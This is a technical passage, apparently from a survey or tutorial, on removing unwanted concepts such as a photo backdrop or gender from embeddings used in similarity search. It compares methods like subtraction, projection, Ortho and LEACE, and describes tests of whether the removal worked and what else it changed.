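The rise comes from B's stripes reading of 1.2, which is due entirely to its wall, since B has no stripes. Subtraction and projection both bring this reading to zero along with the wall, but Ortho preserves it. As a sum of the three concepts, B is now 1.875 parts stripes, 1 part neckline and −1.125 parts background, while A is 5 parts stripes and −3 parts background. Ortho has added stripes to the plain top and left both tops with a negative amount of background, so they look more alike than before.

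C still ranks above B, by 0.991 to 0.942, but its lead is much smaller than after subtraction. A designer who checked only the background readings would think the edit had worked perfectly.

The toy directions overlap far more than most pairs in a real dictionary, so the effect would usually be weaker there. It should be strongest for concepts with close neighbours. Canizales and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their vocabulary only when the cosine between two concepts was above 0.9.

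Ortho also suits short lists of concepts better than large dictionaries. Canizales and colleagues used 150 to 300 concepts in a space of 512 dimensions. If a dictionary has more directions than the embedding has dimensions, usually no vector can satisfy every requirement, and the formula returns a compromise. For example, if a dictionary has two identical background entries, Ortho can't erase one while holding the other fixed, so it removes half of the reading.

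Canizales and colleagues see a clear advantage in the method over approaches that need labels, because they obtain concept directions from captions alone. They average CLIP's embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a {concept}" and, for other vision models, learn a linear map into CLIP's space and another back. But setting one reading of the concept to zero doesn't stop other methods from detecting it. In a check on pictures with wheels, a separate detector trained on labelled examples gave an average of 0.92 before they erased "wheels" and 0.79 afterwards. Erasing "ears", which those pictures don't show, lowered the average to 0.84, so the map itself may account for much of the drop.

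### Blocking every linear classifier

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues set a more demanding goal. After their edit, no linear classifier using the embeddings can distinguish images with the concept from images without it better than one that gives every image the same answer. Among edits that multiply the embedding by a fixed matrix and add a constant vector, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings.

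It requires a set of images with labels saying whether each one shows the concept. From these, the designer computes the mean embedding $\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the embeddings vary, and the difference $\delta$ between the average embedding with the concept and the average without it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the general formula as

$$a'=a-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(a-\mu),$$

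where $P$ is a projection. For a concept that is either present or absent, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that $P$ removes at most one direction, and the formula simplifies to

$$a'=a-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}(a-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}\;\delta.$$

LEACE moves each embedding parallel to the line between the two group averages until the averages coincide. Once fitted, the formula works on new images without labels.

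To see what this does to a search, we can add a fourth picture, D, a plain top with no wall and the embedding $(0,1,0)$. LEACE takes one unit of background away from A and B, which have the wall, and adds one unit to C and D, which don't. The two striped tops become $(2.6,1,0.8)$, and the two plain ones become $(0.6,1,0.8)$. The wall no longer separates any of the pictures, and the stripes are intact despite the overlap.

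However, the cosine between A and B is now 0.781, compared with 0.447 from subtraction, because LEACE gives every picture the average amount of wall instead of removing the wall. This doesn't change the order of the results here, but it would matter to a system that accepts every pair above a fixed score.

LEACE leaves the stripes unchanged only because the wall is equally common behind striped and plain tops. If the collection held A and D twice each, most striped tops would have a wall and most plain ones wouldn't, so LEACE would treat part of the stripes as part of the wall. A's stripe value would fall from 2 to about 1.67, and C's would rise from 2 to about 2.33. One could then tell from the strength of the stripes which striped tops had been photographed against a wall.

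*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes LEACE's guarantee, which covers the whole collection, from one that applies within each task category. It also describes SPLINCE, a related method that keeps LEACE's guarantee and preserves the covariance between the embeddings and a chosen task label, such as "striped".

A guarantee about linear classifiers is relevant to search because, for a fixed query, the dot product is a linear function of the candidate's embedding. If pictures with and without a wall have the same average embedding, they also have the same average dot product with any query. But a search engine ranks individual pictures, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose four pictures with a wall score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four without a wall all score 0. Both groups average 0, yet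 a picture with a wall ranks above one without in three quarters of comparisons. Cosine similarity also divides by the embedding's length, which LEACE doesn't equalise.

If every image has a label, including those that arrive later, Belrose and colleagues offer a more precise version called Oracle LEACE:

$$a'=a-\Sigma_{az}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z-\bar z).$$

Here $z$ is the image's label, $\bar z$ is the average label, and the two matrices are the covariance of the embeddings with the labels and the variance of the labels. The formula subtracts whatever an ordinary linear regression would predict from the label. A shop that records the backdrop of each photograph could apply the formula to its own catalogue, but not to a customer's uploaded picture if the backdrop isn't labelled.

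LEACE takes more computation when the designer needs more edits. Canizales and colleagues fitted it on 500 training images and found it slow, because they had to repeat the matrix calculations for every combination of concepts they wanted to erase. A search engine that removes one fixed concept would fit it only once.

For the wall, subtraction seems the best starting point if the dictionary has a clean background entry, because it changes everything else the least. LEACE is a better option when labels are easy to get and the concept has no clean entry. Ortho is a poor choice for similarity scores whenever the unwanted concept overlaps with a wanted one.

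### Suppressing a concept in text and music search

Text and music search engines also compare embeddings, and researchers have tried removing concepts from their queries. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim trained a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 concepts on about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The language model GPT-4o-mini named each concept from the sentences that activated it most.

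For the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators," the top result was about safety and equipment maintenance. When the researchers set the query's activation for "Industrial Safety" to zero, that result fell to ninth place and sentences about regulations moved up, including one about compulsory rest breaks for drivers.

Ninth place among millions of sentences is still very near the top, so the edit weakened the safety theme without eliminating it. The same thing happened when they removed "Jumping Activities" from a query about a long-jump record. Most of the new top results were about records in other sports, but a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed in fourth place.

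Shin and Kim selected these examples as demonstrations and didn't compare the results with relevance labels, so the examples show that removing a concept can reorder search results, but not how often it improves them. They also rebuilt the query from an autoencoder that explains about 93% of the variance, so some of the reordering may come from the variance it misses. Running the same search with a rebuilt query and nothing removed would separate the effect of rebuilding from the effect of removing the concept.

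Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) measured suppression more systematically in *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*. Their system lets a listener ask for music similar to a track but without, for example, guitar. It embeds audio and text in the same 512-dimensional space, and an autoencoder trained on the audio splits each embedding into a few concepts out of a possible 4,096.

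The system first has to identify which entries stand for "guitar", usually by picking the entry whose direction is closest to the embedding of the word. Guinot and colleagues found that a musical concept is usually spread over several entries, and that the entries closest to its name are often not the ones that recordings activate. When they trained a small classifier to detect a concept in recordings using only the entries closest to its name, it ranked a recording with the concept above one without it about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

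Their alternative searches for a small set of entries that together rebuild the word's embedding while staying close to the embeddings of real audio. With these entries, the classifier reached about 65–80%. The search takes about 20 milliseconds, fast enough to run while a listener waits.

To suppress the concept, the system subtracts from the query's activations and stops at zero:

$$u'=\max(0,\;u-\alpha p).$$

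The list $p$ gives how much of each entry belongs to the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The system then decodes $u'$ and rescales the result to length 1. Stopping at zero prevents the negative amounts that Ortho produced. For example, removing 3 units of a concept from a query that has 2 leaves 0 units instead of −1.

The researchers searched 10,000 test clips with the edited queries and measured the change in the share of the top 100 results tagged with the concept, and in the results' other tags. For all methods, stronger suppression came with more unwanted changes. Their method suppressed the concept more than the word-matching approach did for the same amount of unwanted change. But the curves behind this comparison trace roughly the best tenth of settings at each level of unwanted change, so they show what a well-tuned edit can achieve. The researchers acknowledge that some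 combinations of concept and strength worked poorly.

The finding about names is probably the most useful part for a clothing search, because a designer who types "plain background" and takes the nearest direction could easily edit entries that the photographs never activate.

### Editing the query, the index or both

Both the text and music systems edit only the query. In a clothing search, that would leave the wall in the candidates.

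In the toy example, suppose the wall is removed only from query A, which is then compared with the two plain tops. B, which has a wall, scores 0.680, while D, which doesn't, scores 0.447. B scores higher because its wall still overlaps with A's stripes. If the background were at right angles to the other directions, B's embedding would be $(0,1,2)$ and its score would fall to 0.2, because the wall would add to its length without matching anything in the query. The plain tops get the same score, 0.447, only when the wall is removed from both the query and the candidate images.

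The operator can edit the whole index without running the backbone again. They feed the stored embeddings through the autoencoder to get each image's background activation, then subtract the background's contribution.

The operator could also leave the stored vectors alone and keep the activation beside each one. For dot products, the edited score is then

$$a'\cdot b'=a'\cdot b-u_k^b\,(a'\cdot v_k),$$

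which in the toy example gives $3.4-2\times 1.2=1$. For cosine, the system also needs the length of each edited embedding, so it has to store two extra numbers per image for each removable concept. This makes it possible to turn the removal on and off for each search. There is one catch. Large search engines often use the original vectors to draw up a shortlist before computing exact scores. A striped top that ranks low because of its wall may never reach the shortlist, so the shortlist has to be generous.

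Projection is simpler for dot products, because projecting the concept out of the query alone gives the same score as projecting it out of both the query and the candidate. For A and B, $(1.28,1,-0.96)\cdot(1.2,1,1.6)=1$, which matches the table. An operator who accepts the side effects of projection can therefore edit only the query. With cosine, the operator also needs each candidate's length after projection.

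### Length, strength and match thresholds

A system that scales every embedding to length 1 in advance has to rescale them after removing a concept. If it doesn't, pictures that had a lot of wall end up with short vectors and low scores. With A as the query, B would score 0.120 and D 0.269 because B had more wall, even though only the same neckline remains in both.

Rescaling also carries a risk when a photograph shows almost nothing but wall. The edit leaves its vector very short, and rescaling stretches what remains to full length. In the toy example, a bare wall becomes $(0,0,0)$, for which cosine similarity is undefined. It would be sensible to flag images whose vectors lose most of their length, and either leave them out of the results or score them another way.

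If the autoencoder was trained on unscaled embeddings, the operator has to compute the concept's activation and subtract its contribution before scaling the embedding. Otherwise the amount removed will be wrong.

A designer who is unsure about a concept can remove only part of it. Subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ from both images lowers the dot product by

$$\alpha\,e_k-\alpha^2 u_k^a u_k^b\,\|v_k\|^2.$$

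At half strength, the score for A and B falls by $5.2-1=4.2$, about two thirds of the full 6.4. The cosine drops to 0.781, about a quarter of the way to its full-strength value of 0.447. A slider that runs evenly from 0 to 1 would therefore feel uneven to the user, so the designer should set its scale by looking at results.

Subtracting a fraction of the concept also differs from subtracting a fixed amount, as Guinot and colleagues do. If one picture has one unit of wall and another has two, subtracting one unit from each removes all the wall from the first and half from the second. Subtracting half of each picture's wall leaves half a unit in the first and one unit in the second.

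Any system that accepts matches above a certain score needs a new threshold after the edit. Suppose a shop treats two pictures as the same product if their cosine is above 0.85. Before the edit, both B and C pass as matches for A. Subtracting the wall from every image lowers B's score to 0.447 and raises C's to 1. Since two pairs with the same score can move in opposite directions, the shop can't correct its old threshold by adding or subtracting a constant.

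Removing a concept that two items share can also raise the scores at the top of a search. In each of the three additional cases for which Shin and Kim report scores, all five top scores rose after the edit. For a query about delays to a bridge, the best score rose from 0.8647 to 0.8763 after they removed the bridge concept. Different sentences took the top places, and some sentences that appear in both lists also scored higher. An unchanged threshold would have let more results through.

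The safest way to set the new threshold is to score labelled pairs with the edited system and choose the value that gives an acceptable rate of false matches. The designer has to repeat this for each concept and strength that users can select. A search that only ranks results doesn't need a threshold.

### Keeping the change reversible

Once the operator has overwritten a stored vector, the original can't be recovered from the edited version. After subtraction, A and C are both $(2,1,0)$, so the operator can't tell from the vectors which one had a wall. If a later test shows that the removal hurts searches for white garments, the operator will need the original vectors to undo the change.

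Undoing a subtraction in principle requires storing only one number per image, the coefficient $u_k^a$, because adding $u_k^a v_k$ back restores the original embedding. For projection, the number is the reading $v_k\cdot a$. If the system rescaled the vector after the edit, it also has to store the vector's length before rescaling. The operator also has to save the exact direction used for the edit, because the stored numbers only work with that direction and a retrained dictionary may not contain it.

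Keeping a full copy of the original vectors is simpler, and there is usually enough storage for it. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so a million images need about 16 gigabytes. The copy also helps when the designer wants to remove a second concept. The autoencoder learned from unedited embeddings, so its activations may be unreliable on edited ones. It is better to compute both concepts' activations from the original vector and subtract both contributions together.

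### Naming what should count instead

All these methods start from a concept to exclude. In conditional similarity, the user instead names what should count, such as colour or shape. Roberts and colleagues cite two recent examples. FocalLens (2025) trains a model with instructions to produce image representations for a stated condition. CLAY (2026) adjusts similarity within the embedding space of a model that handles both images and text.

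In the toy example, if a shopper asks for matches by stripes, a method that follows the request should rank C above B even if nobody has identified the wall as a problem. It should also ignore undiscovered nuisances, such as the lighting or the model's pose, which would stay in the score if only the wall were removed.

But a condition also discards everything the shopper didn't mention. C would tie with any other top that had the same stripes, whatever its neckline. Someone who uploads a photograph and asks for "similar" clothes may care about a dozen features but be unable to list them. Here, removing one concept known to be irrelevant preserves more of what the person probably wants.

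The user must also be able to put the condition into words, and the model may not connect those words with the right visual pattern. With Exemplar Retrieval, the user supplies an example pair instead of naming a condition.

A shop could combine the two approaches, removing the wall from every comparison while still letting shoppers ask for matches by colour or neckline. With CSIM, it could do both in the same list of weights, using 0 for the wall and larger weights for the features the shopper names. A system that uses ordinary embeddings would have to remove the wall before applying the condition, and the conditional method might work less well on edited embeddings than on the ones it was designed for.

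## Testing whether the removal worked and what else it changed

After the operator subtracts the background from every embedding, the wall may still affect the search through another direction, or the search may have lost something shoppers need. A designer can't detect either problem from the subtraction formula, but can test for both by rescoring pairs of photographs, training a classifier on the edited embeddings, running searches with known correct results, checking other concepts and groups of people, and repeating the tests with a random direction.

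### Whether the score falls for the right pairs

The easiest test uses one set of pairs in which both photographs show the wall and another in which neither does. The scores should fall in the first set and stay the same in the second. Subtraction passes this test in the toy example. The cosine of A and B, which share the wall, falls from 0.891 to 0.447, while the cosine of the striped top C and the plain top D, which have no wall, stays at 0.447.

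Projection fails on C and D. It raises their cosine to 0.530, because it also weakens C's stripes.

Roberts and colleagues ran the first half of this test on 3,000 pairs of their four-photograph collages, removing shared concepts from one collage and leaving the other unchanged. For Euclidean distance, a lower score means a larger distance.

| Photographs not shared | Cosine: average fall | Pairs where it fell | Distance: average rise | Pairs where it rose |
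|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 95% | 54.3% | 95% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 93% | 17.7% | 92% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 92% | 10.6% | 89% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 91% | 7.6% | 86% |

The cosine falls more when the collages share fewer photographs, probably because each shared photograph then accounts for more of the score. The percentage rise in distance is larger when they share more, because very similar collages start close together and even a small increase is a large percentage.

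When the two collages contain the same four photographs, a fall in cosine similarity is weak evidence that the removal worked, because changing one of two nearly identical embeddings almost always makes them less alike. Pairs with only one photograph in common are a harder test, and the cosine still fell in 91% of those cases.

The remaining pairs aren't necessarily failures. For example, two images with activations of $(10,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ for three concepts at right angles have a cosine of 0.686. Both images contain the first concept, but it is much stronger in the first image, so removing it from that image raises the cosine to 0.816. A designer should look at such pairs before concluding that the removal failed.

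Roberts and colleagues did not run the second half of the test, on concepts that the two images don't share, because of cases like "truck". Removing "truck" also lowered the similarity to a collage with a car. For a designer, the second half is meant to find this kind of side effect. If removing the "wall" concept changes the scores of pairs without a wall, the direction probably contains something other than walls.

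Removing a concept's direction from the score can also remove an unrelated concept, because one direction can respond to both. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) found a direction in an image classifier that responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. They grouped the images that activated it most and took the centre of each group as a new direction, which gave one vector for the police logo on a van and another for dog fur. A designer could do the same with the image pairs whose scores changed unexpectedly, starting with the largest changes.

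The designer can also test the removal with the backdrop swap used to check an explanation. After the removal, pictures of the same garment in front of different walls should have a cosine similarity close to 1. Roberts and colleagues compared altered photographs with the originals in their earlier study of CSIM, the score based on concept activations, though they did not remove a concept. Flipping a photograph gave 0.995, shifting it gave 0.953, and padding it gave 0.917. The grayscale version scored 0.997, so a high score can also mean that the method is barely sensitive to something a shopper would care about, such as color.

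### How far people could steer the score

In the CSIM study, Roberts and colleagues also tested the effect of removing chosen concepts, making five comparisons with photographs from Dress Code, such as striped garments against solid ones. For each concept, they selected up to 200 images that activated it most, drew 20 random pairs per image, and averaged the scores. They set the weights of the relevant concepts to zero to make the garments count as more alike, and kept only those concepts to make them count as less alike.

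| Comparison | All concepts | 59 hand-picked concepts | Relevant concepts set to zero | Only relevant concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and solids | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Florals and stripes | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

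All ten steered averages moved in the intended direction, but the neckline averages barely moved when the researchers zeroed the neckline concepts. Roberts and colleagues think that patterns and other distinctive features dominate the similarity between those garments. The last column fits this explanation. The neckline concepts alone distinguish the garments, so the dictionary represents necklines, but they seem to contribute little to the full score. Alternatively, some of the difference between necklines may be in entries that nobody selected.

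This was a favourable test because it used the images in which the concepts were strongest. The results also cover only the score. The researchers did not ask shoppers whether a striped and a solid shirt with a score of 0.72 are better matches than before, and they leave a user study to future work.

### Whether the edited embeddings still resemble real ones

A score can fall merely because the edit produced a vector unlike any real photograph's. Roberts and colleagues checked for this with two measures. For the out-of-distribution score, they scaled every embedding to length 1, measured how far edited embeddings lay from their nearest real neighbours, and compared that with the usual distances among real embeddings. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the original embeddings would have to move to match the distribution of the edited ones. Lower values are better for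 both measures.

The experiment compared concept removal with six masks that cover one photograph in a collage, including black pixels, random pixels and heavy blur. The table gives out-of-distribution scores averaged over 20 runs and includes the best of the six masks for each backbone.

| Backbone | Best image mask | Concept removal |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| DINOv2 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
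| DINOv3 | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| ViT | 1.22 | 0.76 |

Heavy blur was the best mask for DINOv3, and random pixels were much worse, at 1.89. The Wasserstein distances show the same pattern, although for DINOv3 heavy blur and concept removal both round to 0.06.

On the fashion photographs of VITON-HD, concept removal did better on average only with dictionaries of about 200 concepts or more. Roberts and colleagues attribute this result to the finer concepts in larger dictionaries. The masks in this test covered the 10% of pixels that activated a concept most.

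However, removing a finer concept also tends to be a smaller edit, and an edit that changed nothing would score very well on both measures. A good out-of-distribution score is therefore useful only if the pair test has already shown that the removal has an effect.

The image masks were also extreme. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their masks made the photographs unidentifiable, which isn't necessary, since a lighter blur would preserve some features. In an appendix, they vary the mask strength from 0.1, which keeps most of the original features, to 1.0, the setting in the main experiment. They plot the results against the score for concept removal but don't state in the text at what strength the two are equal. A fairer comparison would use a mask and a concept removal that lower the similarity by the same amount.

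### Whether a new classifier can find the concept

The next test is to train a new classifier to detect the wall from the edited embeddings. The designer needs photographs labelled as having the wall or not, some for training and some held back for testing. If the classifier does better than guessing on the held-back photographs, the embeddings still contain information about the wall, even if the dictionary's entry for it is gone. Otherwise, the classifier found no such information.

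A well-known failure comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from them. One subtracts each neutral word's component along a gender direction. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last entry, which users can then drop. Both methods did well on the measure they were designed to reduce.

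Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. After the first method, the classifier identified the original bias correctly for 88.88% of the words, compared with 98.25% before. After the second, its accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary embeddings.

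The information remained because most pairs of words kept roughly their old similarity. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using labels. After the first method, the clusters still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words.

This result matters for image search because a search returns neighbours. Studio photographs may share lighting, framing and pose as well as a pale wall, and those similarities would keep them together after the wall's contribution is removed. To apply Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour measure, one can count how many of the closest matches to each photograph with a pale wall also have one, before and after the edit. A large share after the edit means the backdrop, or something that tends to appear with it, still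 affects the results.

Removing one direction from image embeddings can be just as ineffective. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP embeddings of faces, from which a linear classifier could detect gender with 94.7% accuracy. Replacing the 100 most gender-related of the 512 entries with neutral values lowered its accuracy only to 94.0%.

One method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, projects out the direction it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats. It then adds the same neutral vector to every embedding. Gender could still be predicted with 92.9% accuracy after removing one direction, 67.7% after five, and 59.3% after ten, compared with about 50% from guessing. Gender was spread over several directions, so removing only the strongest one would have changed very little.

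Even a result at the level of guessing applies only to the kind of classifier used. Take again the toy collection that holds A and D twice each, so that stripes and walls tend to go together. LEACE, which defeats only linear classifiers, leaves these stripe values:

| | With wall | Without wall |
|---|---|---|
| Striped tops | A: 1.67 | C: 2.33 |
| Plain tops | B: −0.33 | D: 0.33 |

If we count A and D twice, the average value is 1 both for pictures with a wall and for pictures without one. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, would therefore give every picture the same probability of having a wall. But among the striped tops, the picture with the wall always has the lower value, and the same is true among the plain tops. A more flexible classifier can learn both rules together.

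*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured this kind of leak in four vision models, using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. After LEACE, a small neural network could still recover the removed attribute among images in the same task category. It correctly ranked an image with the attribute above one without it about 86–90% of the time. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage. For CLIP, a linear classifier that was given the category ranked only 58% of such pairs correctly.

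The contrast is even sharper in face recognition. *TEMPER* (2026) applied 20 rounds of the repeated projection that Zhao and colleagues build on. The worst-case leakage stayed at 95.8%, even though the accuracy of a linear gender classifier fell from 65.1% to 49.5%, which on its own would suggest complete success.

A test of whether the removal worked should use several kinds of classifier and look within categories as well as across the whole collection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains a separate linear classifier for each task class and adds a non-linear one. It finds that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within a class.

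Stronger removal is possible, at least for text. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to recover gender from edited embeddings of short biographies, using three kinds of non-linear classifier. They were 54.3–56.8% accurate, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. A classifier could still identify the person's profession 73–75% of the time. Another text method, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), hides a concept better when it removes more dimensions, but each removed dimension may have held useful information.

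How much the surviving information matters depends on the designer's goal. A shop that wants fairer rankings can tolerate embeddings from which a neural network could still detect the wall, provided the search results no longer depend on it. The standard should be higher for gender or race, because someone with access to the stored vectors could train a network to detect them. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from the remaining cues, even if it never sees gender directly.

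### Whether the results get better

A removal can pass the earlier tests and still make the search worse. To check, the designer needs queries for which people have marked the correct results. The test set should include garments photographed against several backdrops, and wrong answers that share the query's backdrop. Recall@K, a common measure, is the share of queries for which a correct image appears among the first K results. If it doesn't improve, the backdrop may not have caused the bad matches, or the removal may have hurt as many queries as it helped.

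Roberts and colleagues report no such test. Kauffmann and colleagues measured an improvement after reducing CLIP's response to text, but in classification rather than search. Zhao and colleagues removed five gender directions from three models, then searched a set of 1,000 photographs using gender-neutral captions. They measured skew, which is how far the mix of men and women in the first 100 results departs from their shares in the whole set. A skew of 0 means no departure.

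| Model | Recall@1 before | After | Skew before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet50) | 57.2% | 57.0% | 0.188 | 0.118 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 58.9% | 59.7% | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 80.8% | 79.1% | 0.236 | 0.186 |

The skew fell in every model, while recall rose by 0.8 points in one and dropped by 1.6 points in another. The gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about half a point. The skew figures also vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14. These results suggest that a designer can reduce an unwanted influence with little loss of recall, but has to measure that loss for each model.

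Replacing embeddings with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can greatly reduce accuracy, even when no concept is removed. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP's final embeddings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, the accuracy of the smaller of two CLIP models dropped from 56.6% to 36.3%. An operator who rebuilds embeddings therefore needs a control search that uses the rebuilt embeddings with no concept removed.

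Chatzoudis and colleagues got better results by keeping the original embedding. Their method, VS2, amplifies every concept active in an image, computes how this would change the rebuilt embedding, and adds that change to the original. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points on three datasets without using labels. VS2 only strengthens concepts, so its results are better evidence for editing through a dictionary in general than for removing concepts.

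The gains depended on whether the autoencoder suited the images. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the three datasets together and applied it to six others. Accuracy on aircraft fell from 24.9% to 18.6%, and accuracy on scenes fell from 51.8% to 45.8%. They proposed checking each image's reconstruction error first:

$$\text{FVU}(a)=\frac{\|\hat a-a\|^2}{\|a-\mu\|^2}.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the rebuilt embedding and $\mu$ is the average embedding. A value above 1 means the average embedding is a better guess than the rebuilt one. If an image's error exceeds a limit set from unlabelled training images, the system does not edit that image's embedding. With one of these limits, the system edited only 0.09% of the aircraft images, and accuracy returned to 24.9%.

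A shop could use the same measure to detect when customers' photographs differ too much from the catalogue. But skipping the edit for those photographs is riskier in a search than in classification. The wall would still contribute to an unedited photograph's embedding after its contribution had been removed from the others, so that photograph's scores would no longer be comparable with the rest. It would be safer to set such images aside, or to compare the original embeddings whenever either image in a pair fails the check.

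The active concepts may also be the wrong ones for the task. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild embeddings, which encourages it to represent backdrops and poses that don't help recognise an object. To estimate what better selection could achieve, Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar training images to decide which concepts to amplify. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the larger CLIP model gained 21.4 points, compared with 4.1 when VS2 amplified everything. The same procedure without an autoencoder gained 20.2 points, so the labels account for most of the improvement. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is selecting useful concepts, which may be right.

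### Whether other concepts and groups suffer

The designer can check for side effects by training classifiers for attributes the removal should preserve, such as stripes, necklines and sleeve length, and comparing their accuracy before and after. Zhao and colleagues did this for the three attributes in their face embeddings. They removed five or ten directions for one attribute, and the table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers afterwards.

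| Removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Gender, 5 directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Gender, 10 directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Race, 5 directions | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| Race, 10 directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| Age, 5 directions | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| Age, 10 directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

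Removing gender hardly affected age or race. For age, however, removing ten directions instead of five lowered the accuracy for age by only another 0.4 points, while lowering the accuracy for gender and race by about 38 points each. The later directions mostly contained information that wasn't specific to age. A designer should therefore remove directions one or a few at a time, and stop when removing more no longer makes the target harder to detect or starts to harm something else.

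Removing a concept can also worsen performance for particular groups of people. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 16,384 concepts to remove gender from CLIP embeddings, which they tested on CelebA. They measured how much the gender mix of retrieved images differed from that of the whole collection, with 0 meaning no difference. They also grouped people by gender and hair colour and measured how well the model recognised hair colour in the group where it did worst. They scored this with ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

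| Edit | Gender imbalance | Worst group's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set gender concepts to zero and rebuild | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out a direction from the decoder | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out a direction from the encoder | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Encoder projection with blended weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the gender concepts to zero nearly halved the imbalance, but it reduced hair colour recognition to little better than guessing for the group with the lowest accuracy. Measuring only gender balance would have missed this loss. The last version kept nearly all the accuracy but less than half of the encoder projection's reduction in imbalance.

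How the concepts were chosen also mattered. The results above use the concepts whose raw outputs differed most between pictures of men and women. When Bărbălau and colleagues instead used the entries that a linear classifier weighted most heavily, set them to zero and rebuilt the embeddings, the imbalance averaged 0.260, more than twice the original. They also note that reducing one bias can strengthen another, which their method doesn't address.

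Subtraction uses the decoder's directions, which may not be the best choice. In this study, projecting out a direction built from the encoder's weights, which detect concepts, improved gender balance more than projecting out one built from the decoder's weights, which rebuild them. Nobody has shown that the same holds for garment similarity, but comparing the two directions takes little compute.

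Designers often lack a dataset that can show both the benefits and the harms of removing a concept. Some datasets label people's gender or skin tone but provide no way to judge whether search results are useful. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) measures fairness and usefulness on the same captioned photographs. One of its two datasets combines gender with skin tone to form four groups. This can reveal a loss for, say, women with darker skin that neither label would show alone.

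In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, LEACE reduced accuracy mostly on pairs of images from different groups. For a shop, the corresponding pairs would be one photograph with the wall and one without, such as a brand's studio picture and a home seller's picture of the same shirt. The removal is supposed to help with these pairs, so it makes sense to report their results separately.

### Whether a random direction would do the same

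Changing an embedding in almost any way can lower a similarity score. To find out how much of an effect belongs to the concept, the designer can repeat the removal with a random direction. Let $r$ be a random direction of length 1 and $s$ the length of the concept's contribution. In an embedding with thousands of entries, $r$ is almost certainly close to a right angle to both images, so

$$\cos(a-sr,\;b)\approx\cos(a,b)\,\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+s^2}}.$$

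The fraction is always below 1, so the cosine falls. In the toy example, A has a squared length of 13.8 and its wall contribution has length 2. Subtracting a random vector of that length from A would lower its cosine with B from 0.891 to about 0.784. Subtracting the wall contribution lowers it to 0.680, so a random vector would produce about half of the same fall.

Roberts and colleagues don't report a control with random subtractions for their collages. A random subtraction would also lower the cosine in nearly every pair that was reasonably similar to begin with, so the drop in 91–95% of pairs doesn't show that they removed the right directions. The size of the drops could show this if random subtractions of the same length caused clearly smaller drops.

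The control behaves differently if the system edits both images. Subtracting the same random vector from A and B raises their cosine similarity slightly, to 0.901, because it gives them something new in common. Subtracting the wall from both lowers it to 0.447. The control therefore has to match the real edit, including which images it changes.

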